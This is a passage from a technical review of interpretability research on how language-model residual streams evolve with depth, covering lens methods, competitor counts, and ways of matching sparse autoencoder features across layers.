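| Growth in length | 1.59 times | 1.74 times |

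The shares in a column need not add up to 100%, because one describes the change and the other the resulting state. As a check, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the method attributed 100% of the change to rotation. Most of the change over both spans is therefore added content. This also explains why the vectors get longer, since a rotation preserves length. The paper's conclusion that the network does not perform rotations at all is too strong, because the paper also reports that a set of concept directions turns almost rigidly by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next.

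*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found the main departure from rotation in the first layer. It fitted two maps to each layer, one restricted to rotations and one that could be any fixed linear map. The extra accuracy of the unrestricted map measures how much the layer stretches or skews the whole cloud. In both models tested, this distortion was three to five times as strong in the first layer as in any later one.

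The two results are compatible because they measure different remainders. Bhattacharya and Kolli's remainder is everything a rotation misses, including updates specific to each token. The extra accuracy in *Through the Looking Glass* reflects only what one linear map can do to all tokens alike. The first layer may mostly stretch the whole cloud of token vectors, while the last layers may add different content to each token.

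### Counting the competitors of a final state

Distances between neighbouring layers show how far the stream moves but not whether it is getting closer to its final state. To measure this, Mudarisov and colleagues ran 1,024 web passages of 256 tokens through Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and recorded the state at the last token after every block. The state after the last block is the passage's endpoint. At each layer, they counted how many of the other 1,023 endpoints were closer to the passage's current state than its own endpoint was, and called these endpoints competitors.

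Endpoints are a reasonable but imprecise stand-in for predictions. Endpoints with the same most likely next token are closer together on average. The cosine distance between two endpoints (one minus their cosine similarity) correlates with the difference between their predicted probabilities, with coefficients ranging from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

After the first block, states in all six models were already closer to their own endpoints than to the average alternative, but many individual alternatives were closer than the state's own endpoint. By Euclidean (straight-line) distance, five of the models had hundreds of these closer alternatives through much of their depth. When measured by cosine distance, the number of closer alternatives often fell earlier.

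Part of the early preference comes from the last token of the passage. Mudarisov and colleagues tested this on a separate set of passages, comparing each with 39 others that ended in the same token and 39 that did not. After the first block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of the endpoints from passages with the same last token were competitors by cosine distance, compared with 6% of the others. Even among passages with the same last token, the average preference for a state's own endpoint remained, so the rest of the text seems to matter too.

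But an early state would be more similar to its own endpoint than to others even if all the updates were unrelated, because its endpoint is the sum of that state and the later updates. In the earlier example of perpendicular updates of equal length, the state after 2 of 64 updates has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{3/65} \approx 0.21$ with its own endpoint and about 0 with an unrelated one. Greater similarity to its own endpoint at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has begun to compute its prediction.

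#### Why a straight path admits no new competitors

Mudarisov and colleagues proved that if a state moves in a straight line towards its endpoint, alternatives can stop being competitors but none can become one. Let $x$ be the current state, $y_i$ its own endpoint and $y_j$ an alternative. Define the margin as the difference between the squared distances:

$$m_j(x) = \lVert x - y_j \rVert^2 - \lVert x - y_i \rVert^2 = 2x \cdot (y_i - y_j) + \lVert y_j \rVert^2 - \lVert y_i \rVert^2$$

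The alternative is a competitor when the margin is negative. The $\lVert x \rVert^2$ terms cancel, so the margin changes at a constant rate as $x$ moves along a straight line. At the endpoint it equals $\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. If the margin is 2 somewhere on the path and 6 at the end, it stays between 2 and 6 in between, so the alternative cannot become a competitor after that point.

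The same argument works for cosine distance, where the margin has the same sign as $x \cdot (u_i - u_j)$, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the endpoints scaled to length one. This dot product also changes at a constant rate along the line and ends at zero or above.

In the real models, new competitors appeared by cosine distance even over depths where the average number of competitors was falling, so the affected states cannot have moved in a straight line to their endpoints. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the most sustained turnover. By Euclidean distance, almost no new competitors appeared over much of the depth, and most of the change came near the end.

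However, a straight path is easy to rule out. Perpendicular updates change the stream's direction at every step, so even unrelated updates would produce a path that isn't straight. Mudarisov and colleagues also acknowledge that the new competitors do not show that a model searches among candidate outcomes.

#### Progress that distance does not show

In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the Euclidean distance to the endpoint hardly changed while the direction of the state kept improving. This is possible because distance depends on length as well as direction. Let $s$ be the length of the state divided by the length of its endpoint, and $c$ the cosine similarity between them. The squared distance, in units of the endpoint's length, is

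$$\frac{\lVert x - y_i \rVert^2}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2} = s^2 + 1 - 2sc$$

If a state has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with its endpoint and a length ratio of 0.4, the squared distance between them is $0.16 + 1 - 0.16 = 1$. If the cosine similarity then rises to 0.4 and the length ratio to 0.8, the squared distance is $0.64 + 1 - 0.64 = 1$. The angle between the state and its endpoint has fallen from 78 to 66 degrees, but the distance between them hasn't changed.

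The number of competing endpoints can fall steeply over the same path. Suppose all endpoints have the same length and the alternatives point in random directions in a 100-dimensional space.

| Cosine similarity to own endpoint | Length ratio | Relative distance | Expected competitors out of 1,023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | about 23 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | about 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | about 0.02 |

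Random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a gradual turn can eliminate nearly all competitors within a few layers. A sharp fall in their number can therefore happen without a sudden change in the stream.

A count of competitors depends on how the endpoints are arranged as well as on how the state moves, and real endpoints are not evenly spread. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a statistical model that assumed evenly spread endpoints misestimated the share of competitors by a factor of about 19 on average. One that matched the endpoints' average and main directions of variation was off by a factor of about 1.3.

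### Where the information about the prediction lies

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, looked for the directions that contain information about the next token. They trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each lens applies an affine map, meaning a matrix and a constant vector, before the usual final normalisation and output matrix:

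$$\tilde h_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\, h_\ell + b_\ell$$

With $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ at zero, this is the ordinary logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues measured how well the stream directions that $A_\ell$ amplifies most matched between neighbouring layers. The score is the average cosine of the angles between the subspaces these directions span, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. It rose over the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the end. They divided the network at the two bends in this curve into phases averaging 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth.

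After the first layer, the trained lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction at a fifth to a third of positions. The logit lens's top prediction matched it at about 1% of positions in the early phase and 30 to 50% in the last phase. But a trained lens can make a state look more advanced than it is, because the lens itself can learn patterns such as "United" often preceding "States".

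The subspaces also need careful interpretation because the matrix $A_\ell$ describes only the lens's correction. A direction that the output matrix already decodes correctly does not appear in it. After the last block, no correction is needed, so the strongest directions of $A_\ell$ are meaningless. Some of the fall in the score at late layers could therefore come from the corrections shrinking.

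The number of phases also depends partly on the method. The procedure finds one bend in each half of the network, so it would produce three phases for any profile that rises, levels off and falls. The positions of the bends are more informative. As models got deeper, the middle phase grew while the last phase kept nearly the same number of layers. A last phase of six layers would fill 21% of a 28-layer model but only 9% of a 64-layer one, so it is better to describe where the last phase starts by counting layers from the end than by giving a fraction of the depth.

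In the early phase, MLP updates were two to three times as long as attention updates in Qwen2.5, while the two were more similar in length in OLMo2. In the middle phase they were closer in length in both families, and in the last phase MLP updates were longer in all the models. Updates were nearly perpendicular to the stream throughout. They varied along the most directions in the middle phase. In the last phase they grew up to ten times longer and, in seven of the eight models, varied along fewer directions.

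Oskin's results from small models suggest the same late role for MLPs. Oskin passed each sublayer's update through the final normalisation and output matrix, then measured the angle between the result and the model's final scores for all tokens. For attention updates, the angle stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every depth. For MLP updates, it was about 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55. When Oskin divided the predicted token's score among the updates, the last few MLPs contributed almost all of it and attention almost none. This division counts only direct contributions, though, and those MLPs may depend on information that attention brought from other tokens.

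Oskin also suggests why attention avoids these output directions. Attention averages values from different positions, so if the values contained predictions, those predictions would be mixed together. Turning the values 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as turning them 10 degrees in a random direction. Without the averaging across positions, the two rotations did almost equal damage.

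#### Guda's prediction-anchored decomposition

Guda started from the prediction itself. Let $\hat u$ be the output matrix's vector for the token that the model finally predicts, scaled to length one. The decomposition splits each state $h$ into four perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F$$

The part $h_P$ lies along $\hat u$. After removing it, Guda applied PCA to the states of many prompts. The directions along which the prompts differed most give $h_D$, the next strongest give $h_S$, and $h_F$ is everything else. The prediction direction is the same at every depth, so changes between layers come from the stream and not from a changing reference.

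In ten instruction-tuned models, the states of 224 short questions had a participation ratio of about 4 in the $D$ part and 10.5 in the $S$ part. Neither ratio depended on the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. Guda attributes this to the fixed way models read out their predictions. A simpler explanation is the limited variety of the prompts, which are only 14 questions in 16 wordings each. Fourteen questions can differ along at most 13 directions, and the wordings vary in only four respects. When Guda used a more varied set of 96 story prompts, the ratio for $D$ rose from about 4 to about 14.

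The prediction direction was also nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variation between prompts, at 84 to 87 degrees averaged over depth. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so this is about what one would expect by chance and does not show that models keep their predictions separate from other variation. More interestingly, the angle fell near the end of the network, to 73 degrees for the short questions and 81 or 82 for the more varied prompts.

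The $F$ part contributes little to the prediction the output matrix would make at the current layer, but it can still affect the final prediction through later layers. About an eighth of the way through the network, scrambling $F$'s direction changed the next-token probabilities about 60 times as much as halving its length, measured by KL divergence. Scrambling $F$'s direction also had far more effect than any change to $D$ or $S$, partly because $F$ covers thousands of dimensions and the others only a few.

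### Which depth boundaries recur

Almost every measure shows a change in the last layers. Updates lengthen fastest in the last third of Llama 3.1 8B, the non-rigid remainder peaks at the final transition, and the directions that trained lenses correct shift in roughly the last fifth. In Oskin's 12-layer models, the logit lens settles on the final prediction at layer 9.2 on average. These results are not independent, because a few very long updates could produce several of them. However, they come from different models and research groups, and the depth at which the change starts varies.

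Several studies also find changes early in the network, but the extent ranges from a single block to a third of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* finds unusual stretching only in the first layer, which fits Song and Zhong's finding that GPT-2's first block turns the stream almost perpendicular to its embeddings. Bhattacharya and Kolli find larger movements across the early layers, and with the trained lenses, the boundary falls at about a fifth of the depth. These may be different changes that occur in the same part of the network.

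In the middle, the boundaries depend on the measure. Dimension gives the clearest example:

| Measure | States compared | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension, Cheng and colleagues | Different texts | Peaks in the early to middle layers, then falls |
| Effective rank, Lombardo and colleagues | 16 million tokens from many texts | Rises over about the first fifth, then levels off |
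| Participation ratio, Oskin | Tokens from many texts | Drops to about 10 in the middle, then rises above 70 |
| Effective rank, *How Language Models Compress and Compare* | Tokens of one prompt | Falls to a minimum at an intermediate layer, then rises |

The same middle layer could count as a peak, a plateau or a bottleneck, depending on the row. The studies used different models and measured different properties. Growth along a few directions lowers the participation ratio without necessarily changing the intrinsic dimension. Tokens within a prompt can also become more alike while different prompts move apart.

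The depth at which a prediction emerges is equally uncertain. Many predictions appear after the first layer when read with a trained lens, but most appear near the end when read with the logit lens. Competitor counts fall at depths that depend on the model and the type of distance. Anyone claiming that a model "decides" at a particular layer therefore needs to specify the measure.

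## Matching sparse autoencoder features between layers

Measurements of the whole residual stream show how far its vectors move between layers, but not which properties of the text they carry forward. Researchers can follow individual features with sparse autoencoders, but each layer's dictionary has its own numbering, so they first have to match features between layers. Their conclusions about which features persist depend heavily on the matching method.

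### Firing together or pointing the same way

One way to match features is to run text through the model and look for features in neighbouring layers that fire on the same tokens. Another is to compare their decoder directions using cosine similarity, which needs no text because the directions are part of the SAE's weights.

Matching features by the tokens they fire on and matching them by direction can give different results. If an MLP writes a feature along a new direction and a later layer erases the old copy, the feature still fires on the same tokens, but its new direction has a cosine similarity near 0 with the old one. Two features can also share a direction while the later one fires only where the earlier one fires most strongly.

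A feature may have no match in the next layer because the model dropped it, because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it, or because that SAE split it into several narrower features. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different dictionaries, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE can function well without reproducible features. A 60% match rate between neighbouring layers would therefore indicate little change if two SAEs trained on the same layer matched on only 70% of features, but a lot of change if they matched on 99%.

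### Matching by activity in GPT-2 Small

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Balcells, Lerner and colleagues matched features by when they fire. They used existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, and compared all pairs of features in adjacent layers (more than 6 billion) over 10 million tokens. They had briefly tried cosine similarity but dropped it after unpromising early results.

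A feature counted as having "passed through" if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of some feature in the next layer. A feature without such a partner in the next layer "disappeared", and one without a partner in the previous layer "appeared". More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Some features lasted much longer, including one for the word "panic", which continued from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step.

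The threshold of 0.95 is very strict. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and its successor fires equally strongly on 900 of them and nowhere else. For features this rare, the correlation is approximately

$$\frac{900}{\sqrt{1000 \times 900}} \approx 0.949$$

A feature that loses a tenth of the tokens it activates on can count as one feature disappearing and another appearing. In one real pair, with a correlation of 0.82, the layer 8 feature is described as "long number sequences" and the layer 9 feature as "phone numbers", which looks more like a feature becoming specialised than like a disappearance. Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold by judging whether GPT-3.5's descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Some of those descriptions were wrong. For example, a feature for the words "pad" and "pads" had the label "words related to padding or cushioning".

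They also checked whether the features that disappeared were still in the stream but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. To do this, they measured how much of the next SAE's reconstruction error lay along each feature's old direction. They found no sign of the missing features there, and suggested that the features had split or merged. However, this check would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

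#### Combinations that resemble logic gates

Some features seem to combine several earlier ones. To find them, Balcells and colleagues used two asymmetric measures. Necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does, and sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does.

Two earlier features each had a necessity of at least 0.999 for a layer 2 feature for Estonia, which resembles an AND gate. One responded to places in the Baltic region, and the other to place names, especially Estonian ones. Two other features responded to different uses of "Life", one of them to names such as MetLife Stadium. Each was almost sufficient for a later feature for the word in general, which resembles an OR gate.

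Each measure establishes only one of the two conditions for a gate. If both earlier features are necessary, the Estonia feature never fires without them, but both could still fire on "Latvia" when the Estonia feature doesn't. An AND gate also requires the two earlier features to be jointly sufficient. An OR gate also requires the later feature to be inactive when neither earlier feature is active.

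Features may also correlate because they share a cause, without one influencing the other. To test for influence, Balcells and colleagues removed the earlier feature in a sample of pairs and measured the change in the later one. The average effect was larger for more similar pairs on all their similarity measures, so the matches contain some causal information. Removing one feature at a time can miss a real influence, because a second, redundant feature may keep the later one active.

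### Tracing a feature's origin by its direction

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) returned to cosine similarity and added the outputs of attention and MLP layers to the comparison. This let them investigate which sublayer a new feature came from. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and SAEs with about 16,000 features each.

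They start with a feature in the stream after a block and scale its decoder direction to length one, giving a vector $f$. They then look for its closest match in three other dictionaries, trained on the stream before the block, the attention output and the MLP output. If $d_k^{(P)}$ is the direction of feature $k$ in dictionary $P$, the score is

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

The three scores suggest where the feature came from:

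| Match in the previous stream | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Processed: already present, then modified |
| Low | High | Newborn: written by this block |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Cosine matching lets several features share the same predecessor. An earlier approach paired the features of two layers one to one, so it had to match every feature to a partner, including new ones. Laptev and colleagues used each approach's matches between layers 14 and 15 to predict the state at layer 15, and cosine matching gave better predictions.

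#### Origins by depth

To check that the scores reflect what happens on real text, Laptev and colleagues took 5,000 tokens from web pages, children's stories, mathematics and code. For every active feature in the stream, they noted which of its three closest matches were active on the same token. They labelled a feature "From RES" if only its match in the previous stream was active, "From MLP" if only its match in the MLP output was, and "From nowhere" if no match was active.

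The mix of these groups changed with depth. In layers 0 to 5, "From nowhere" and "From RES" were the most common. The pattern was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 onwards, a growing share of features came from the previous stream, while "From MLP" peaked around layer 18 and then declined. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that late layers create fewer new features. Balcells and colleagues found more features appearing and disappearing in late layers, but they studied another model and matched features only if their activity was almost identical. A feature can keep roughly the same direction while firing on different tokens.

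The "from nowhere" group was the largest overall, but it may include features with several partial sources as well as matching errors. A feature's group also varied between tokens, so these labels describe individual activations better than they describe features.

Few features in Gemma seemed to come from attention, probably because of the SAEs used. The published attention SAEs for Gemma take the heads' values before the output matrix, where they have 2,048 dimensions rather than the residual stream's 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own SAEs on the attention output, but suspect that they did not train them well enough, since low-rank attention outputs can leave many SAE features dead. With published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, attention was a much more prominent source of features. The division into three ranges of depth also appeared in Llama, at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16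 and 17 to 31.

#### Following a feature through the whole model

Laptev and colleagues traced features over many layers by linking each feature's closest matches in consecutive layers into a flow graph. In a graph built from a particle physics feature in layer 24, most of the predecessors from layer 7 onwards also concern particle physics. At layer 17, the closest match in the MLP output is a feature for gauge theories, with a cosine similarity of 0.79, and the stream feature shifts in theme from measurements towards gauge bosons.

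At layer 7 of the same graph, the scores are 0.82 for the MLP output and 0.30 for the previous stream. Laptev and colleagues call the feature processed, but the low stream score would fit a newborn feature equally well. The best match among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so 0.30 is unlikely to be chance. But the matched direction accounts for only 9% of the squared length of the feature's direction. The boundary between a modified feature and a new one is partly a matter of choice.

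The graph begins in layer 0 with a feature for neglect or care in family relationships, which has no obvious connection to physics. Long chains can lose the original feature even when adjacent features match closely. If the cosine similarity is 0.9 at each step and each change is perpendicular to all the earlier directions, the similarity between the first and last features falls to $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ after 20 steps.

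#### Removing the predecessors

To test whether a feature depends on its matched predecessors, Laptev and colleagues subtracted a predecessor's contribution from the residual stream or from a sublayer's output at layers 6, 12 and 18, and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked far better than removing a random choice from the five closest, so the ranking by cosine similarity is informative even among those five.

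Removing a feature's only active predecessor weakened the feature more than removing one of several did. Switching off a feature with several active predecessors usually required removing all of them. In many cases the feature stayed active even with no matched predecessor left, so the model must have other ways of producing it that the flow graph does not include.

The graphs can still be useful for steering. When Laptev and colleagues suppressed physics topics in generated text, intervening on matched features in several layers worked better than intervening only on the starting features.

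### Strong effects that cosine similarity misses

A feature can be hard to match because it has several sources. Take three perpendicular vectors of length one, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, and let a target feature point along their sum. Its direction is

$$t = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad v_i \cdot t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

Each source contributes equally to the target but has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with it, so a similarity threshold of 0.7 would miss all three. The target's strength is 1.73 when all three sources are present and 1.15 when one is missing. If the target fires only above 1.5, it needs all three sources.

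Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for such cases in Pythia-160M, between layers 7 and 8. They trained SAEs on the stream after layer 7, the MLP output of layer 8 and the stream after layer 8. They then searched 20 million tokens for triples of a stream feature $s$, an MLP-update feature $u$ and a resulting stream feature $t$.

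To rank a triple, they compared the average strength of $t$ under different conditions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{E[t \mid s, u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\text{std}(t)}$$

Suppose $t$ has an average strength of 1 over all tokens, 2 when $s$ is active, 3 when $u$ is active and 7 when both are. If the effects of $s$ and $u$ added up, the average with both active would be 4. The score is the remaining 3 divided by the standard deviation of $t$.

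They could not test every possible triple, so they kept the strongest candidates on each token and discarded those with too few examples. They then removed $u$'s contribution from the MLP output on tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, and passed the altered stream through the SAE again. They counted an effect as strong if the average strength of $t$ changed by at least two of its standard deviations. For Gemma-3-4B, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

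| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder direction with those of the stream feature and the update feature. In Pythia, a search for matches above 0.7 would have missed 88.0% of the strong effects, so low cosine similarity is poor evidence against a connection. High similarity is still a good sign of one, since 70.2% of the triples with an update–target cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

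The Gemma result is weaker, partly because it covers only the top of the ranking. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines would have included 68.2% of the strong effects found there, compared with 13.8% for the 30,000 with the highest stream–target cosines. The difference from Pythia may come from the models, the layers, the SAEs or the incomplete test.

#### What the update ablation measures

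Droste and colleagues conclude that most strong transitions depend on the stream feature and the update feature together. Their main ablation removes only the update feature, so it does not test this conclusion. To show that the stream feature also matters, they would need to repeat the ablation on tokens where the stream feature is inactive.

There is also a simple explanation for many of the low cosines. The model adds the MLP's output directly to the stream, so no further computation takes place between the ablation and the measurement. Removing an update feature with strength $z_u$ and decoder direction $d_u$ changes the target's input to the SAE by exactly

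$$-z_u \,(e_t \cdot d_u)$$

where $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, which the SAE uses to detect the feature. The cosine comparison uses the target's decoder direction instead, and the two can differ considerably. The only other factor is the SAE's rule for which features stay active. In the Pythia SAEs, this is a competition for the top 100 places, so removing one feature can admit or exclude another. Comparing $d_u$ with the encoder vector might recover many of the effects that the decoder cosine misses. The same formula applies when Laptev and colleagues remove a predecessor from an MLP output, which makes those tests weaker evidence about the model than removals from the previous stream.

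The 38,125 triples with strong effects are not all separate connections, because one update–target pair can appear in many triples with different stream features. A change of two standard deviations can also be small for a rare feature. If the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, a feature that fires with strength 10 on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a change of two standard deviations is only 6% of its usual strength.

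A smaller experiment by Droste and colleagues tests the model's own computation. They removed a stream feature before the MLP and measured the change in an update feature. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect. Because these were the most promising pairs, the figure is weak evidence about typical pairs, but it shows that particular MLP updates depend on particular features already in the stream.

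### One dictionary for every layer

Researchers can avoid matching features by training one dictionary on several layers at once. They have to decide before training what counts as the same feature in different layers.

#### Multi-layer SAEs

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from after every block, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature therefore has the same decoder direction at every layer, but its strength can vary. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in all later layers, since the stream preserves earlier contributions unless a later layer cancels them.

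Lawson and colleagues found that most features were active at only one layer on any single token, though the layer differed between tokens. They treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance, both over all tokens and on each token. For example, a feature that fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 9 over all tokens but 0 on each token. If it instead fired equally at layers 3 to 9 on every token, both variances would be 4.

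In Pythia models, a feature's variance across layers on a single token was only 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. Features did spread across layers when the analysis combined many tokens, with an individual feature's variance at 54 to 88% of the variance over all features. This share generally rose with model size.

One possible reason is that feature directions drift with depth, so a different dictionary entry fits best at each layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by passing each layer's vectors through a tuned lens, which maps them into the final layer's space. Activity on individual tokens became somewhat more spread out, but the overall pattern remained. A tuned lens is trained to preserve predictions, so it may not align every feature, and drift remains a plausible explanation.

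The dictionary also loses information. Replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the five Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B. Some features that seem to stop at one layer may continue in the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder gives each feature its own decoder direction at every layer but only one strength per token. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, describe the standard version. If $h^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the crosscoder computes

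$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell h^\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h^\ell = W_d^\ell z + b^\ell$$

A crosscoder's encoder combines the vectors from all the layers into one list of feature strengths $z$, using a ReLU to set negative values to zero. A separate decoder for each layer then reconstructs that layer's vector from $z$. The crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same across layers if it fires on the same tokens, even if its direction changes completely.

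In a small example from the note, two features are present over five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 entries to describe this, while a crosscoder could use three.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, so the layers must share a lot of structure. The crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

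Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side of it, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. This drift fits the results of Lawson and colleagues, whose dictionary cannot track a feature that changes direction. It also suggests that the residual stream does more than carry vectors from earlier layers forward unchanged.

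Another crosscoder compared the stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those only in the output, and those in both. The MLP may have newly computed the features found only in its output. One of these responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were features for particular words such as "special" or "exceptional". Features found in both places often had quite different directions in each. MLPs may therefore relay many existing features along new directions, which would help explain the drift.

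In a crosscoder, the ratio of a feature's strength between two layers is fixed, because it depends only on the decoder weights. If a feature appears in early layers on easy sentences and in late layers on difficult ones, the crosscoder must split it into separate features or average the two cases. A multi-layer SAE can represent this difference, but it cannot follow a feature whose direction changes between layers.

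### Training features to correspond

If a crosscoder feature has strong decoder directions at many layers, it seems natural to call it a cross-layer feature. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, show that this can be misleading. They trained crosscoders on eight positions in the middle of four models and compared two measures of how far a feature extends over layers. One uses the lengths of its decoder directions. The other sets the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and measures the resulting relative change $S^\ell$ in the feature's strength. The feature's functional coherence is

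$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell}$$

Functional coherence equals 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. The measure based on decoder lengths has the same range. In Pythia-410M, the decoder measure averaged more than 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. The crosscoder's features wrote to nearly every layer but read mainly from one or two.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. A more favourable interpretation is that the encoder needs to read only one layer to detect a feature present at all eight. Low functional coherence shows which layers the encoder uses, but the feature may still be present in the others.

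The two proposed changes are factorisation and layer masking. Factorisation builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so a change at one layer also affects the others. Layer masking randomly hides some layers from the encoder during training, which penalises features that depend on a single layer. Factorisation alone did not raise functional coherence, but adding masking with a probability of 5% per layer doubled it.

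The table gives the average F1 score, out of 100, for detecting categories such as news topics and programming languages from the features. The results do not show that drawing on more layers made the features more useful.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
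| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised crosscoder performs best without masking in every model, so the improvement over the standard version comes from factorisation. Masking spreads each feature's inputs over more layers but lowers the score. A language model classed far more features as meaningful concepts in the masked version than in the standard crosscoder (2,045 against 160 in GPT-2 Small). Without the same count for the unmasked factorised version, we can't tell whether factorisation or masking was responsible. Each result also comes from a single training run.

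#### Predicting the next layer's features

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, build the correspondence into training more directly. Each layer keeps its own dictionary, but its features have to predict which features will be active at the next layer. Training starts at the final layer, whose features must reproduce the model's output, and works backwards. If $z^{(\ell+1)}$ is the list of feature strengths at the next layer and $\hat z^{(\ell+1)}$ is the prediction from layer $\ell$, training minimises

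$$\lVert \hat z^{(\ell+1)} - z^{(\ell+1)} \rVert_2^2$$

To measure how closely features correspond, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied the next layer's encoder matrix by the current layer's decoder matrix. Each entry of the product measures how strongly one feature could activate another through the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a feature's five strongest connections accounted for 49.5% of its total connection strength on average with the new method, compared with 34.5% for crosscoders and 20.6% for ordinary SAEs. The new method's connections were the most concentrated in all eight models.

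Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that these measures overlap with the training objective. A control with the same amount of extra training but the usual reconstruction target had much less concentrated connections, so the difference comes from predicting features. Forcing all layers to share one encoder gave the least concentrated connections of any method, at 18.5% in GPT-2 Small, which shows that features with the same index in every layer do not necessarily correspond.

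In a separate test, removing the most active features had an average effect of 0.216 on the model's output, against 0.185 for the strongest comparison method, an SAE that also trains on the model's output. The features therefore matter to the prediction. The test does not show that a feature at one layer causes its matched feature at the next, because it measures only the change in the output.

Other researchers keep ordinary SAEs and improve the matching afterwards. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) treats matching as an optimal transport problem, finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. It then merges related features from several layers into larger groups.

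### Can a method that rewards persistence be evidence for it?

Each method builds in some assumption about how features relate across layers:

| Method | What identifies a feature across layers | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Similar activity or direction | Nothing about other layers |
| Multi-layer SAE | The same direction | Directions that are useful at many layers |
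| Crosscoder | One strength per token | Features that help reconstruct many layers |
| Factorised crosscoder with masking | One strength per token | Features detectable from several layers |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | Prediction by the previous layer's features | Features that predict the next layer's |

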